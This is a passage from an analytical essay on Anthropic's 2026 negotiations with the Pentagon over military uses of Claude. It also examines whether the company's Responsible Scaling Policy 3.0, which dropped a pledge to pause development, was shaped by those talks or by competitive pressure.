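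Amodei justified the limit on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not good enough to do the job reliably. That objection weakens as models improve, whereas a threshold applies only once a model is good enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was closer to the reasoning behind a threshold, because it depended on what AI newly makes possible.

Weapons design was not one of the two uses in dispute at the end, so a later complaint from the Pentagon is puzzling. In a CNBC interview on November 20, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, Michael said that Anthropic's terms still barred customers from using Claude for "weapons development". He may have meant the company's ordinary terms, which many defense contractors would have signed. If Anthropic's 2024 ban on government agencies designing weapons with Claude was still in its military policy when the talks began, it was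 presumably among the restrictions the company offered to drop.

In that case, Anthropic was prepared to let the Pentagon design weapons with Claude in the same month that it published a framework naming weapons development as a possible danger and declined to test for it. A commercial motive would explain this well, but so would respect for the government's authority. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He was under pressure and writing about military operations, but his statement is the clearest sign that anyone at Anthropic defers to the government on conventional arms.

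### The framework rewrite of February 24

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.0 also added the row on weapons development.

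*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restructured policy, gives three reasons for the change. First, the company had found capability levels harder to judge than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also could not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The announcement does not mention the Pentagon or say that Anthropic was dropping a pledge to pause.

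Apart from the date, the best evidence for a link is Anthropic's remark that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Its dispute with the Pentagon was part of the same political climate. A military customer might also prefer a supplier that has not promised to stop developing its product under certain conditions.

But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's demands concerned usage restrictions, not the framework. If Anthropic had weakened its framework to please the Pentagon, we would expect it to have conceded what the Pentagon was asking for, and two days later it refused. Anthropic also could not have written the new policy in response to that day's meeting, because it published a long risk report and a safety roadmap along with it. However, the negotiations had been going on since the fall, so they could still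 have influenced the policy.

Competition is a more likely commercial reason than defense revenue for dropping the pledge. A pause would have stopped Anthropic from improving the models it sells to all its customers, while its rivals kept improving theirs.
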